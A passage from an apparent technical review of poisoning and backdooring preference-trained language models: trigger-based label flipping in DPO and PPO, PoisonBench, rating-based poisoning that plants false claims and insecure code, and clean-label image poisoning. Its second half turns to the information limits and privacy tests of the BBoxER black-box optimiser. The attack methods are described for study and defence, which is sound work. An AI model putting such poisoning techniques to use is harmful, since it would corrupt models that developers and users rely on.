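| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
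| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the data, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. This result is the basis for the paper's headline claim that 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough to poison DPO. After two passes, however, the same 212 pairs had almost no effect.

The claim also holds less well on the paper's other measure, in which a clean reward model scores how much more harmful the answers become when the trigger is present. For Mistral after five passes, 0.5% selected poison scored 1.62, compared with 3.01 for 4% random poison. Selected poison at 1% scored 4.57, more than random poison at 5%. Gemma showed a similar pattern. About 1% is therefore a safer estimate across the three models, which is still much less poison than an attacker would need with random selection.

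It isn't obvious why the selection works. Flipping a pair with a high d gives it a large weight under the clean model, but the victim starts with equal weights on all pairs. A likely explanation is that the selected pairs contrast a clearly harmful response with a clear refusal, so each flipped pair gives a clear training signal for the behaviour the attacker wants. The weights on the flipped pairs would then grow during training, as the model learns to refuse from the clean pairs and its preferences increasingly conflict with the flipped labels.

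The attacker needs to know the starting model to achieve this efficiency, because the best pairs to poison differ between models. Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with those of Mistral and Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who guessed the wrong starting model might do little better than one who chose pairs at random.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. The noise calculation suggests that the attack needed more data because flipped labels without a trigger compete directly with unflipped labels on the same kinds of prompts.

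Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger, as the gradient would suggest. Discarding the pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Discarding those with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poisoned pairs but few of the randomly chosen ones. These results are consistent with the model having already learned the poisoned pairs well by the time the developer inspects it.

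The paper contrasts its 0.5% poisoning rate for DPO with the roughly 4% that Rando and Tramèr report for PPO. The two figures differ in more than the training method, because the DPO attack used selected pairs and the PPO attack used random ones. When Pathmanathan's team poisoned both methods with random pairs, the results were similar, and the backdoor appeared at around 4 to 5%. They tried to make the comparison fair by giving DPO two passes over the data, to match one pass for the reward model and one for PPO.

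The evidence that selection helps less against PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr, who found no reliable gain from flipping the pairs that a reward model ranks most confidently. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage structure makes the selected poisoned pairs less effective. This is plausible, but they did not run their own selected pairs through PPO to test it.

### Poisoning rate and model size

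Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of models in *PoisonBench*, 22 in all, mainly with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of an Anthropic preference dataset by adding a harmless-looking trigger, "What do you think?", to the prompts and a mention of a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) to the chosen responses. They measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target after the trigger than a cleanly trained model did.

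The increase, averaged across the four targets, ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the trigger, nearly all the models mentioned the targets about as often as their clean versions did.

Model size did not reliably predict resistance to poisoning. Llama 2 became less vulnerable as it grew, with an average increase of 66.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 12.0 at 13 billion. The Qwen-2.5 models mostly became more vulnerable, with the average increase rising from 8.0 points at half a billion parameters to 31.0 at 7 billion and 78.3 at 14 billion, before falling to 54.0 at 32 billion.

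These averages combine very different results for different targets. The same procedure made Llama-3.1-8b mention Trump in 47% more of its responses but immigration in under 1% more. For Llama-2-7b, the increase was about 95 points for Starbucks and only 4 for Tesla. Four targets are too few to establish a trend with model size when similar attacks on one model vary this much. A developer who tested only one target could also easily conclude that a vulnerable model was safe.

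The benchmark's other attack altered 5% of a different dataset, UltraFeedback, which scores responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The attackers reversed pairs according to one of these scores, favouring pairs whose responses had similar overall quality. A reversed label in such a pair looks less suspicious to someone checking the data.

Fu's team report a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the attack's effect, and conclude that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically. This conclusion suggests that the effect rises with the logarithm of the rate. If so, going from 0.5% to 1% adds as much as going from 2% to 4%, and removing half the poison would help only modestly. The relationship cannot hold all the way down to zero, however, and Pathmanathan's selected pairs had no visible effect at 0.1%.

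### Ratings from ordinary users

The attackers described so far could edit prompts, and some could also write responses. Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers, but those ratings help train a model that everyone uses.

DPO can train on responses that the model would never produce, but this attacker can't supply them because every response must come from the model. The coin-flip prompt described earlier therefore makes the model produce the false response often. The smaller open models Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta produced the planted statement in 47% and 68% of attempts, respectively. GPT-5 did so in 43%, so being good at following instructions does not protect a model.

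Most of the training experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than a method that needs pairs. The attackers supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. After training, Zephyr chose a planted statement about a fictional animal over a true one 51% of the time, up from 5%. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin-flip prompt raised this to 65%, probably because the training prompt then resembled what later users would ask.

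The attack also worked on false financial news. The model chose the false headlines in 34% of tests before the attack and 80.7% after it. It still chose them in 73% of tests when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly's team found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, and this result extends it to training on ratings.

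However, multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions about the fictional animals or the news, the model usually gave its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it produced the planted claims in only 16% of its responses. Insecure code was much easier to plant. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. It had presumably already learned that pattern, so the ratings only had to make it more common.

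The DPO test used 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, with the same prompts and planted statements about fictional animals. The effect was much smaller, with poisoned answers in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 51 or 65%. The experiment shows that some of the effect carries over to DPO. It gives no reason to think DPO is especially easy to poison through ratings, but a single configuration can't show that it is resistant either.

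### Poison with correct labels

Checking the labels would expose many of these attacks, but *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) presents one that leaves every label correct. It targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and hides the poison in image changes too small for people to notice easily.

In one experiment, the attacker wants the model to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Each poisoned pair contains a photograph of Biden, the question "Who is this person?", the correct name as the chosen response and Trump's name as the rejected one. A human checker would approve every pair. The attacker alters each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255 so that training on the correct answer also makes the model more likely to call Trump "Biden".

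The method relies on predicting what a gradient step will do. Let T be the model's average preference for the correct answer over the attacker's on photographs of Trump, measured in log-probability per token. The attacker wants T to become negative. For each poisoned pair, Jian and Yang calculate the score

−β σ(−d) × ∇T · (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)).

The dot denotes a dot product, which is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions. A high score means that a small training step on this pair should reduce T, to a first-order approximation that treats the step's effect as linear. The attacker first adjusts the images to align their gradients with the goal of reducing T, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs.

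Since σ(−d) is 1/2 for every pair at the start, the initial ranking depends only on the directions of the gradients. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried selecting pairs by gradient direction and found it less effective than ranking them by d. But they looked for pairs that agreed with the average gradient of the data, while Jian and Yang looked for pairs that serve a particular goal.

Jian and Yang tested three tasks on Qwen3-VL-2B. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the model called red traffic lights green in 98% of tests and misidentified Trump in about 80%. Making it call red cars blue was harder and succeeded in 66.5% of tests at a poisoning rate of 5%. The model's answers about ordinary images of Biden, green lights and blue cars stayed largely correct.

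The image changes account for most of the success. Random changes of the same size had a success rate of at most 2.5%, while crafted images without the final selection reached between 59.5% and 91.8%. Selecting the highest-scoring pairs added another 6 or 7 percentage points.

Plain label flipping did slightly better on two of the three tasks, with 83.8% for Trump and 98.5% for traffic lights, so the new attack's main advantage is that it survives inspection. It is also harder to carry out, since Jian and Yang compute the gradients from the weights of the victim's starting model, although they report that the poison also transfers between models. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each attack changed the answer to one narrow question.

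Jian and Yang also derive a condition under which the preference is sure to reverse. Let ψ_p be the average score of the poisoned pairs, ψ_c the average score of the clean ones, and κ the alignment needed to reverse the preference in a given number of steps. When ψ_p exceeds κ and κ exceeds ψ_c, the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs must be greater than

(κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ).

If ψ_c is 0 and κ is 1, poison with an average score of 11 needs a ratio of 10%, and poison with an average score of 51 needs 2%. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a smooth loss, so it can't be used to predict the threshold for a real training run. It does show that the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of the danger, because one better-crafted pair can replace several weaker ones.

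### How many pairs an attacker needs in theory

Nika and colleagues ask how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make the trained model match a chosen target. They represent each response by a list of numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights ω. The language model's log-probabilities are also weighted sums of the features, with weights θ, plus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

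The attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair with any difference in features. The developer then minimises the loss exactly, including a penalty of strength λ that discourages large weights. For DPO, the penalty is on the distance between θ and the original model's weights θ₀.

If there is no clean data and the attacker needs to match the target almost exactly, the number of poisoned pairs required for DPO is approximately

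(λ / 0.278) × ‖θ_target − θ₀‖²,

where the double bars measure the distance between the two sets of weights. The 0.278 is the maximum of x/(1 + e^x), which limits how much one pair can contribute. With λ at 1 and a distance of 10, the attacker needs about 360 pairs. A target twice as far away needs four times as many.

When the developer already has n clean pairs, the theory gives only a lower limit for DPO, which is this number minus n. Subtracting n accounts for the possibility that the clean data already move the model towards the target. With 1,000 clean pairs, the limit in the example is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

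For RLHF, the theory gives an upper limit. In the case that matches DPO, where each prompt gets a single response, the attacker needs at most about

(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278

pairs, where ω contains the reward weights that would produce the target. This grows in proportion to the clean data, but an upper limit doesn't show that the attacker needs so many. For instance, if ω has length 1 and there are 1,000 clean pairs, the formula gives about 7,200 poisoned pairs, seven for every clean one. Published attacks have succeeded with far fewer, although their goals were narrower than fixing the model's entire behaviour.

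Nika and colleagues compare the two limits and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves further from the original model. This appears to contradict Pathmanathan's paper, but the penalty may explain much of DPO's advantage. If the reward and the language model use the same features, the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with ω replaced by β(θ − θ₀), and only the penalty differs. A penalty of strength λ on θ − θ₀ is equivalent to one of strength λ/β² on ω, which is 100 times as strong when β is 0.1.

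In the example, a distance of 10 in θ corresponds to an ω of length 1, so with no clean data an attacker needs about 360 pairs against DPO and at most 4 against RLHF. This gap would disappear if the developer made the two penalties equally strong. Ordinary DPO has no separate penalty on the distance from θ₀, so the result is weak evidence that DPO is safer in practice.

The theory also assumes that RLHF finds the best possible language model for the corrupted reward. In practice, PPO can reinforce only responses that the model samples, and this has been the main obstacle for attackers.

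### Whether DPO is more fragile than RLHF

DPO may be more fragile because its attackers avoid the sampling obstacle, which probably defeated Sanderson's attack on the reward model alone. In tests by Dutta's team, attacks at 1% poisoning were also somewhat more successful against DPO than against PPO, but the team used different models for the two methods.

RLHF has its own weakness, because a corrupted reward model can extend the attacker's preference to comparisons outside the poisoned pairs, as Baumgärtner's reward model did. Training then searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO does not do this search, and the poisoning affects other responses only as far as the language model generalises from those in the training pairs.

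In the most direct comparison, Pathmanathan's test with random pairs, DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable. The evidence therefore supports saying that DPO's vulnerabilities differ from PPO's, and that DPO is probably more vulnerable to an attacker who can choose or write preference pairs but can't touch any other stage of training. It doesn't support the claim that DPO fails at an eighth of the poisoning rate that PPO can withstand. Testing that claim would require running the same selected pairs through both methods, starting from the same model.

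## How a comparison-based optimiser trains a model

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) presents BBoxER as an extra stage that developers can add after any other training, including reinforcement learning, so it doesn't have to replace RLHF or DPO.

### The algorithm

BBoxER starts with a trained model m₀, a dataset, a budget of b rounds, a random seed and an optimiser. The optimiser searches over a list of numbers, x, which specifies a change to m₀. If every number in x is zero, m₀ does not change. Each round has five steps.

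1. The optimiser proposes a new x.
2. The software applies x to m₀, which gives a candidate model.
3. The software compares the candidate with earlier ones, either on the whole dataset or by counting users' votes.
4. The optimiser receives the outcome, which is one of a fixed number of possible answers, and adds it to the choice sequence.
5. The optimiser uses the outcome to update its internal state, such as the best x so far and the size of the next change.

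After b rounds, the optimiser recommends an x, and the software applies it to m₀ to produce the final model.

Most of Labiad's experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The optimiser compares each candidate with the current model on every training problem, and the one with more correct answers wins. Problems that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the result. If a candidate corrects 60 of the current model's mistakes and makes 39 new ones, it wins by 21, however many of the other 7,374 problems both models get right.

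If users vote instead, the optimiser needs only the overall winner, so their questions and the models' responses could stay on their own devices.

The random seed fixes every random number the optimiser draws. Anyone who had m₀, the seed, the optimiser's settings and the choice sequence could therefore rebuild the final model without seeing any training examples.

### Four rounds with the one-fifth rule

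The simplest optimiser in the paper is OneFifth, a (1+1) evolution strategy. The notation (1+1) means that one current model competes with one new candidate and the better of the two survives. The optimiser proposes

x′ = x + σz,

where x is the current best list, z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the step size. If the candidate wins, x′ replaces x and σ doubles. If it loses, x stays the same and the optimiser multiplies σ by 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84.

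Each win doubles the step size and four losses halve it, so one win and four losses leave it unchanged. The steps grow when more than a fifth of candidates win and shrink when fewer do. The rule comes from mathematical work on simple functions, where progress is fastest when about a fifth of candidates win.

In this example, x starts at zero and σ at 1. The table follows one entry of x, which multiplies one of the model's weights by e^(0.01x). The random draws and the numbers of correct answers are invented.

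| Round | σ | Random draw | Candidate's x | Weight multiplied by | Current model's correct answers | Candidate's correct answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.008 | 5,900 | 5,921 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −1.10 | −1.40 | 0.986 | 5,921 | 5,874 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 1.017 | 5,921 | 5,919 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.41 | −0.30 | 0.38 | 1.004 | 5,921 | 5,930 | 1 |

The choice sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the optimiser recommends the candidate from round 4. Losing by 2 in round 3 has the same effect as losing by 47 in round 2.

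A changed outcome, however, changes every later candidate. With three more correct answers, the candidate in round 3 would have won. The current x would then be 1.64 and the step size 3.36, and the same random draw in round 4 would give a candidate at 0.63 instead of 0.38.

### Which parameters change

Labiad and colleagues change only a small part of the model, because the number of evaluations a black-box method needs tends to grow in proportion to the number of values it searches over. They tried three kinds of update. Each multiplies existing weights by e^(0.01x), where x depends on the kind of update, so a typical first step changes a weight by about 1%. The table gives the sizes for Llama-3.1-8B.

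| Update | Part of the model | Numbers in x | Weights affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Query matrix of the first attention layer | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Broadcast | Query matrices of all 32 attention layers | 131,072 | 537 million |
| Rank-1 | Output layer | 132,352 | 525 million |
| Full | All normalisation layers | 266,240 | 266,240 |

A broadcast update adjusts the query matrices, which help determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It gives all the weights in a column the same multiplier, so 4,096 numbers can adjust a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. A rank-1 update adjusts the output layer, which turns the model's internal signals into a score for every possible next token. It gives each row and each column a number, and each weight's multiplier is the product of its row's number and its column's number. The normalisation layers, which rescale the signals that pass through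 the model, have so few weights that each can have its own entry in x.

Even 4,096 numbers are a lot to search with 150 comparisons. Labiad and colleagues suggest that the method can still work because only a few combinations of changes matter for the task. Restricting the update might also limit what an attacker could plant, but the claimed guarantee doesn't rely on this, because the proofs hold for any way of turning x into a modified model.

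### How many answers a comparison can return

A comparison's branching factor, k, is the number of different answers it can return. Each answer carries at most log₂ k bits, so k limits how much the optimiser learns from the data in each round. Labiad and colleagues give these upper limits on the average k per candidate model.

| Optimiser | Average branching factor, at most |
|---|---|
| OneFifth and other (1+1) methods | 2 |
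| Differential evolution | 2 |
| Differential evolution that tracks the best candidate | 3 |
| CMA-ES or D-CMA, equal weights | 2 |
| CMA-ES or D-CMA, weights by rank | 2√μ |
| Bet-and-run with three runs | (3 × 2^(b/3))^(1/b), which is below 2 |

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones partly by adding the differences between existing ones. It then checks whether each new candidate is better or worse than its parent. Some versions also track the best candidate so far, which adds a third possible result, that the new candidate is the best yet.

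CMA-ES draws λ candidates at random from a distribution, keeps the best μ, and shifts the distribution towards them. D-CMA is a version that needs less computation because it adjusts the spread of each number in x separately. There are fewer than 2^λ ways to pick μ candidates out of λ, which is a factor of less than 2 per candidate on average. But modern versions usually give better candidates more weight, so the order of the chosen candidates also matters, and there are μ! times as many possible outcomes.

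For the 266,240 numbers in Llama's normalisation layers, the usual formula gives a population of 41. The average branching factor is about 1.9 if D-CMA keeps the best 20 without ranking them, and about 5.3, or 2.4 bits per candidate, if it ranks them. A budget of 150 candidates covers only three complete populations, so D-CMA can adapt only a few times.

Bet-and-run splits the budget among several independent runs and keeps the run with the best result. With three runs of b/3 rounds each, the final model depends on which run was kept and on the choices made in that run. That gives 3 × 2^(b/3) possible outcomes, or an average branching factor of about 1.27 when b is 150.

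This figure seems too low for 3-OneFifth, the version used in the experiments. As the paper describes it, 3-OneFifth spends half the budget on three parallel runs and the other half continuing the best one. The final model then depends on b/6 choices from the parallel stage and b/2 from the continuation, which gives 3 × 2^(2b/3) outcomes and an average of about 1.6. This is still better than a single OneFifth run.

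A low branching factor doesn't necessarily give an attacker fewer outcomes to change. Bet-and-run still makes about b comparisons, and ranking part of a population depends on many close comparisons at once. The bound on poisoning assumes b two-way decisions by majority vote, which describes OneFifth better than D-CMA.

### Optimisers that use scores

Not all gradient-free methods are comparison-based. Much of the recent work on gradient-free post-training uses evolution strategies that rely on the numerical value of each score. OneFifth is also an evolution strategy, but researchers now often use the term for methods that average many random changes.

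Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this approach to every parameter of models with up to 8 billion. In each round, they create N = 30 copies of the model, add random noise εₙ to each, and measure the rewards Rₙ. The update is

θ_new = θ + (α/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ, with Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and α sets the size of the update. The sum moves the model towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the result as an approximate gradient.

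Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. Evolution strategies beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven models, even though the team tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout.

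The BBoxER bounds don't carry over unchanged to this update, because it uses the candidates' scores directly. Suppose the developer tests 30 candidates on 800 problems, α is 0.0005, and the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If one altered answer changes one candidate's score by 1/800, its Z changes by about 0.125, and a typical parameter moves by an extra two millionths. The poison can influence only the weights given to 30 random directions, so it has less control than it would over a gradient. But the final model is almost certain to change, and BBoxER's argument requires a high probability that it doesn't change at all.

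The scores also carry more information. Each of the 30 scores can take 801 values, so a round can pass up to 289 bits from the data to the model, whereas OneFifth passes one bit per round. Labiad and colleagues suggest that their framework might extend to optimisers that receive a limited number of bits from each score, but leave this for future work. This extension could limit how much information reaches the model, but it wouldn't restore the argument about unchanged outcomes.

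Some evolution strategies use only comparisons. Earlier versions replaced each reward with its rank, a step Qiu's team left out for simplicity. A ranking of 30 candidates would carry at most 108 bits per round, and small changes in the scores often wouldn't change the order. But an attacker would have more chances to swap two candidates than in a single comparison, because a ranking has many neighbouring pairs.

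Zeroth-order gradient estimates work similarly with fewer candidates. MeZO (2023) tests the model after a small random change and after the opposite change, then moves along that direction in proportion to the difference in loss, so it uses the size of the difference as well as its sign. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses simplified changes, called low-rank perturbations, to test large populations efficiently. In a language-model pretraining experiment, a population of 2, which resembles MeZO, did much worse than larger ones.

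*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how useful the scores are. Populations of 2 could improve models on GSM8K without reward normalisation, but made them worse with it. With only two candidates, the Z formula always gives the same two opposite values however close their scores are. If the paper used this formula, the version that failed kept only which candidate did better. However, that version still took a full step after a near tie, while OneFifth keeps the current model unless the candidate beats it.

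GRPO uses both scores and gradients, so the data can affect the update in far more than a few ways. Labiad and colleagues exclude it from their bounds for this reason. Training without gradients doesn't necessarily change the model less. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that evolution strategies make larger updates than GRPO and alter a larger share of the parameters.

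### What comparisons give up

A rule that keeps a candidate only if it beats the current model can miss much of the improvement that evolution strategies find. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 candidates per round. For much of the training, every candidate did worse than the current model, yet the model kept improving.

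In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes drawn at the same scale nearly all have the same length and damage the model by a similar amount. Those that happen to point partly in a useful direction do slightly less damage. Averaging the candidate changes, weighted by their scores, preserves that useful direction while the unrelated parts largely cancel out, shrinking by a factor of √N for N candidates.

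OneFifth would reject all of these candidates and reduce its step size until some began to win. When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller changes, some candidates won, but training was much slower. They ran this test using the score-weighted average rather than OneFifth, so the result doesn't directly measure how OneFifth would have done.

Another version uses only comparisons. It picks the best of the 30 candidates, even if all are worse than the current model, and takes a much smaller step in that direction. This version improved the model, though clearly less than the weighted average did. A comparison-based method can therefore make progress without finding a better candidate, but it gains less from the same evaluations.

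### How much BBoxER learns

Labiad's most thorough experiment used D-CMA to adjust all the normalisation layers of each model, with GSM8K as the training data. The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy on the test problems over five seeds.

| Model | Before | After 150 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 79.98% | 82.90 ± 0.37 | 83.55 ± 0.36 |
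| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.26% | 77.79 ± 0.41 | 78.57 ± 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.97% | 55.24 ± 0.92 | 56.65 ± 0.26 |

After 300 rounds, Qwen answered about 47 more of the 1,319 test problems correctly, and Llama-Instruct about 17 more. The standard deviations measure variation between seeds, but not the error from the choice of test problems, which were the same for every seed. For a single score near 78% on a test of this size, that sampling error is about 1.1 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than this figure implies, but the gain for Llama-Instruct is still small, and the gain for Qwen is more convincing.

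Results from the attention layers were mixed. When Labiad's team adjusted only the first layer of the Llama base model for 150 rounds, OneFifth gained 1.64 ± 1.28 points across three seeds and D-CMA gained 0.49 ± 0.19 points across two seeds. COLengler, another (1+1) method, lost 0.41 ± 0.41 points across two seeds.

Adjusting all 32 attention layers gave larger gains, from 1.13 to 2.27 points after 150 rounds. The largest gain in this experiment was 7.12 points, after 300 rounds of 3-OneFifth, while runs of 450 and 600 rounds each gained 5.61. These are single runs, so the 7-point gain may be partly luck. The same run gained 4.99 points on GSM+, a harder variant of GSM8K. On SVAMP, a set of simpler problems, all six models did slightly worse than the original.

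More rounds don't reliably improve the model. In a test with one seed per model, Labiad and colleagues added 7,500 harder mathematics problems to the training data and ran D-CMA for up to 1,200 rounds. Llama-Instruct peaked at 78.70% on GSM8K after 750 rounds and fell to 77.79% by the end. The base model had identical scores on all eight benchmarks after 300 and 450 rounds, presumably because none of the 150 candidates in between beat the best one so far.

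The method also did little for tasks outside mathematics. After 1,200 rounds, the base model gained 0.85 ± 0.16 points on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, and 0.24 ± 0.21 on the harder ARC Challenge. Labiad and colleagues suggest that BBoxER works best when the model is already fairly good at the task. They aimed to show that the method learns something under its restrictions and didn't claim to match the best results from gradient training.

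### What each round costs

On 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a round took 25 seconds with Qwen. With Llama, it took 30 seconds in the normalisation-layer experiments and about 40 in the output-layer and attention-layer experiments. Three hundred rounds with Qwen therefore take about two hours, or 33 GPU-hours.

That is feasible for a company, but it produces few outcomes. Each candidate must answer all 7,473 training problems, so 300 rounds produce about 2.2 million answers. With OneFifth, the optimiser would receive only one bit of information from every 7,473 answers. Labiad's ordinary fine-tuning runs went through the same data only two or five times.

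BBoxER saves memory because it only runs the model, without computing or storing gradients. Evolution strategies share this advantage but can need even more evaluations. Dailey's runs used 500 rounds of 30 candidates on 800 problems, or 12 million answers. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often need substantial GPU time.

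Developers could use less compute per round by testing candidates on a random sample of the problems. But the gains per round are small, often a handful of problems in a thousand, so with a small sample the candidates would frequently tie or the worse model would score higher by chance.

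## How much information passes from the data to the model

A developer who runs BBoxER picks the starting model, the seed, the optimiser and the budget in advance, and the data then affect only the outcomes of the comparisons. The developer can therefore count how many different models a run could produce. This count limits how much of the data the final model can store and how far it can overfit, but it is a poor defence against poisoning.

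### Counting the possible models

The first candidate is the same whatever the data contain, because the optimiser draws it from the seed alone. Each two-way comparison then at most doubles the number of possibilities, so there are at most two versions of the second candidate, four of the third and eight of the fourth. After b rounds, the optimiser can recommend at most 2^b different models. In the four-round example with the one-fifth rule, the choice sequence 1, 0, 0, 1 picked out one of 16 possible models. For other branching factors k, the limit is the product of the k values over all rounds.

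After 150 rounds, there are at most 2^150 possible models, or about 1.4 × 10^45, so 150 bits are enough to specify any one of them. That is the size of about 19 characters of plain text. The limit doesn't depend on how many parameters BBoxER changes.

This limit assumes that the data can't influence the model in any other way. A developer who tries five seeds and keeps the model with the best training score multiplies the number of possible final models by five, which adds 2.3 bits. In the experiments by Labiad and colleagues, the final model was the candidate with the highest training score in the run. OneFifth already identifies that candidate as it runs, but for D-CMA the selection can add another 7 bits. If D-CMA also ranks the candidates it keeps, at about 2.4 bits per round, 150 rounds can pass on about 360 bits instead of 150.

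More seriously, the count covers only the information that BBoxER adds to the starting model. If an earlier stage of training used the same examples, that model may already have memorised them.

### What a gradient can carry

A gradient has an entry for every parameter. Labiad and colleagues estimate that each mini-batch, the group of examples behind one gradient step, carries about 256 billion bits into a model with 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. The correct figure is 128 billion bits (8 billion times 16), or 16 gigabytes. Theirs would be right for 32-bit precision. The mistake hardly affects their point that a few mini-batches could carry as many bits as all of Wikipedia, which they put at over 400 billion, though this would take about four gradients instead of two.

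Both figures measure capacity, however, and a gradient can't carry more information than the batch it comes from. Suppose a GSM8K problem and its solution take up 500 characters of 8 bits each. A batch of 128, the size Labiad's team used for fine-tuning, then holds about half a million bits, and the whole training set holds about 30 million. Fine-tuning on GSM8K could in principle pass on all 30 million, so counting bits doesn't usefully limit what the model could learn from the data. A BBoxER run with 150 two-way comparisons can pass on at most 150 bits, about 200,000 times fewer.

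Reinforcement learning with a checker can fall in between. If the prompts are public and the model writes eight responses to each, a checker that returns only right or wrong passes on at most 8 bits per prompt, or about 60,000 bits in one pass over GSM8K. If the prompts also count as private data, this limit does not apply, because the gradient depends on their text.

### Recovering the training data

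Labiad and colleagues use the count to show that nobody can extract the training data from what BBoxER adds to a model. They call a training method vulnerable to extraction for a list of n different datasets if someone who sees the final model can always tell which one the developer used. With a fixed seed, BBoxER can produce at most 2^b models. If n is greater than 2^b, at least two datasets must lead to the same model, and no one can tell from that model which of them was used.

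If 151 of the 7,473 problems in GSM8K each had an alternative version, choosing one version of every problem would give 2^151 possible datasets, twice as many as 150 comparisons can distinguish. If all these datasets were equally likely, an observer who saw only the comparison results would guess correctly at most half the time. With alternative versions of 170 problems, the chance would be at most about one in a million.

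This result protects the dataset as a whole but not every item in it. A ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, so a choice sequence of 150 bits has room for four of them. The bit count therefore doesn't rule out a run leaking one particular number. Such a leak is implausible, though, because each comparison adds up thousands of answers, so a single record seldom affects the outcome.

### A test with membership inference

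A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular example was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts its text. Labiad and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GSM8K, to compare BBoxER with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning of the normalisation layers only, and DP-AdamW, which is gradient training with added noise for differential privacy. Their paper names the Instruct version of the model in one place and the base version in another.

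They used two kinds of measurement. The first is the average change in the model's loss per token on the training problems, computed over either the whole text or only the worked solution and answer. A small change leaves an attacker little to detect. The second is how well an actual attack separates 500 training problems from 500 test problems. The attack's AUC is the probability that it gives a random training problem a higher membership score than a random test problem, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

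| Training method | Loss change, whole text | Loss change, solution | AUC | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 passes | 0.225 | 0.506 | 0.797 | 7.88 |
| Fine-tuning, 2 passes | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.608 | 3.79 |
| Fine-tuning, normalisation layers, 5 passes | 0.0060 | 0.0462 | 0.510 | 0.45 |
| DP-AdamW, 5 passes | 0.866 | 0.217 | 0.540 | 2.05 |
| BBoxER, 150 rounds | 0.0007 | 0.0029 | 0.515 | 0.15 |
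| BBoxER, 300 rounds | 0.0010 | 0.0037 | 0.499 | 1.97 |
| BBoxER, 1,200 rounds | 0.0063 | 0.0117 | 0.505 | 3.87 |

Two passes of fine-tuning and 1,200 rounds of BBoxER improved accuracy by about the same amount, but fine-tuning changed the loss on the solutions 34 times as much. The attack reached an AUC of 0.608 against fine-tuning and 0.505 against BBoxER.

The other AUC scores differ much less. With 500 problems of each kind, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.018. The three BBoxER scores and the score for fine-tuning the normalisation layers are therefore all consistent with guessing. DP-AdamW's 0.540 is slightly more than two standard errors above 0.5, which is weak evidence that it leaks more than BBoxER. The table doesn't give an AUC for the model before training, so some of the small differences could come from the starting model or from differences between the two sets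 of problems.

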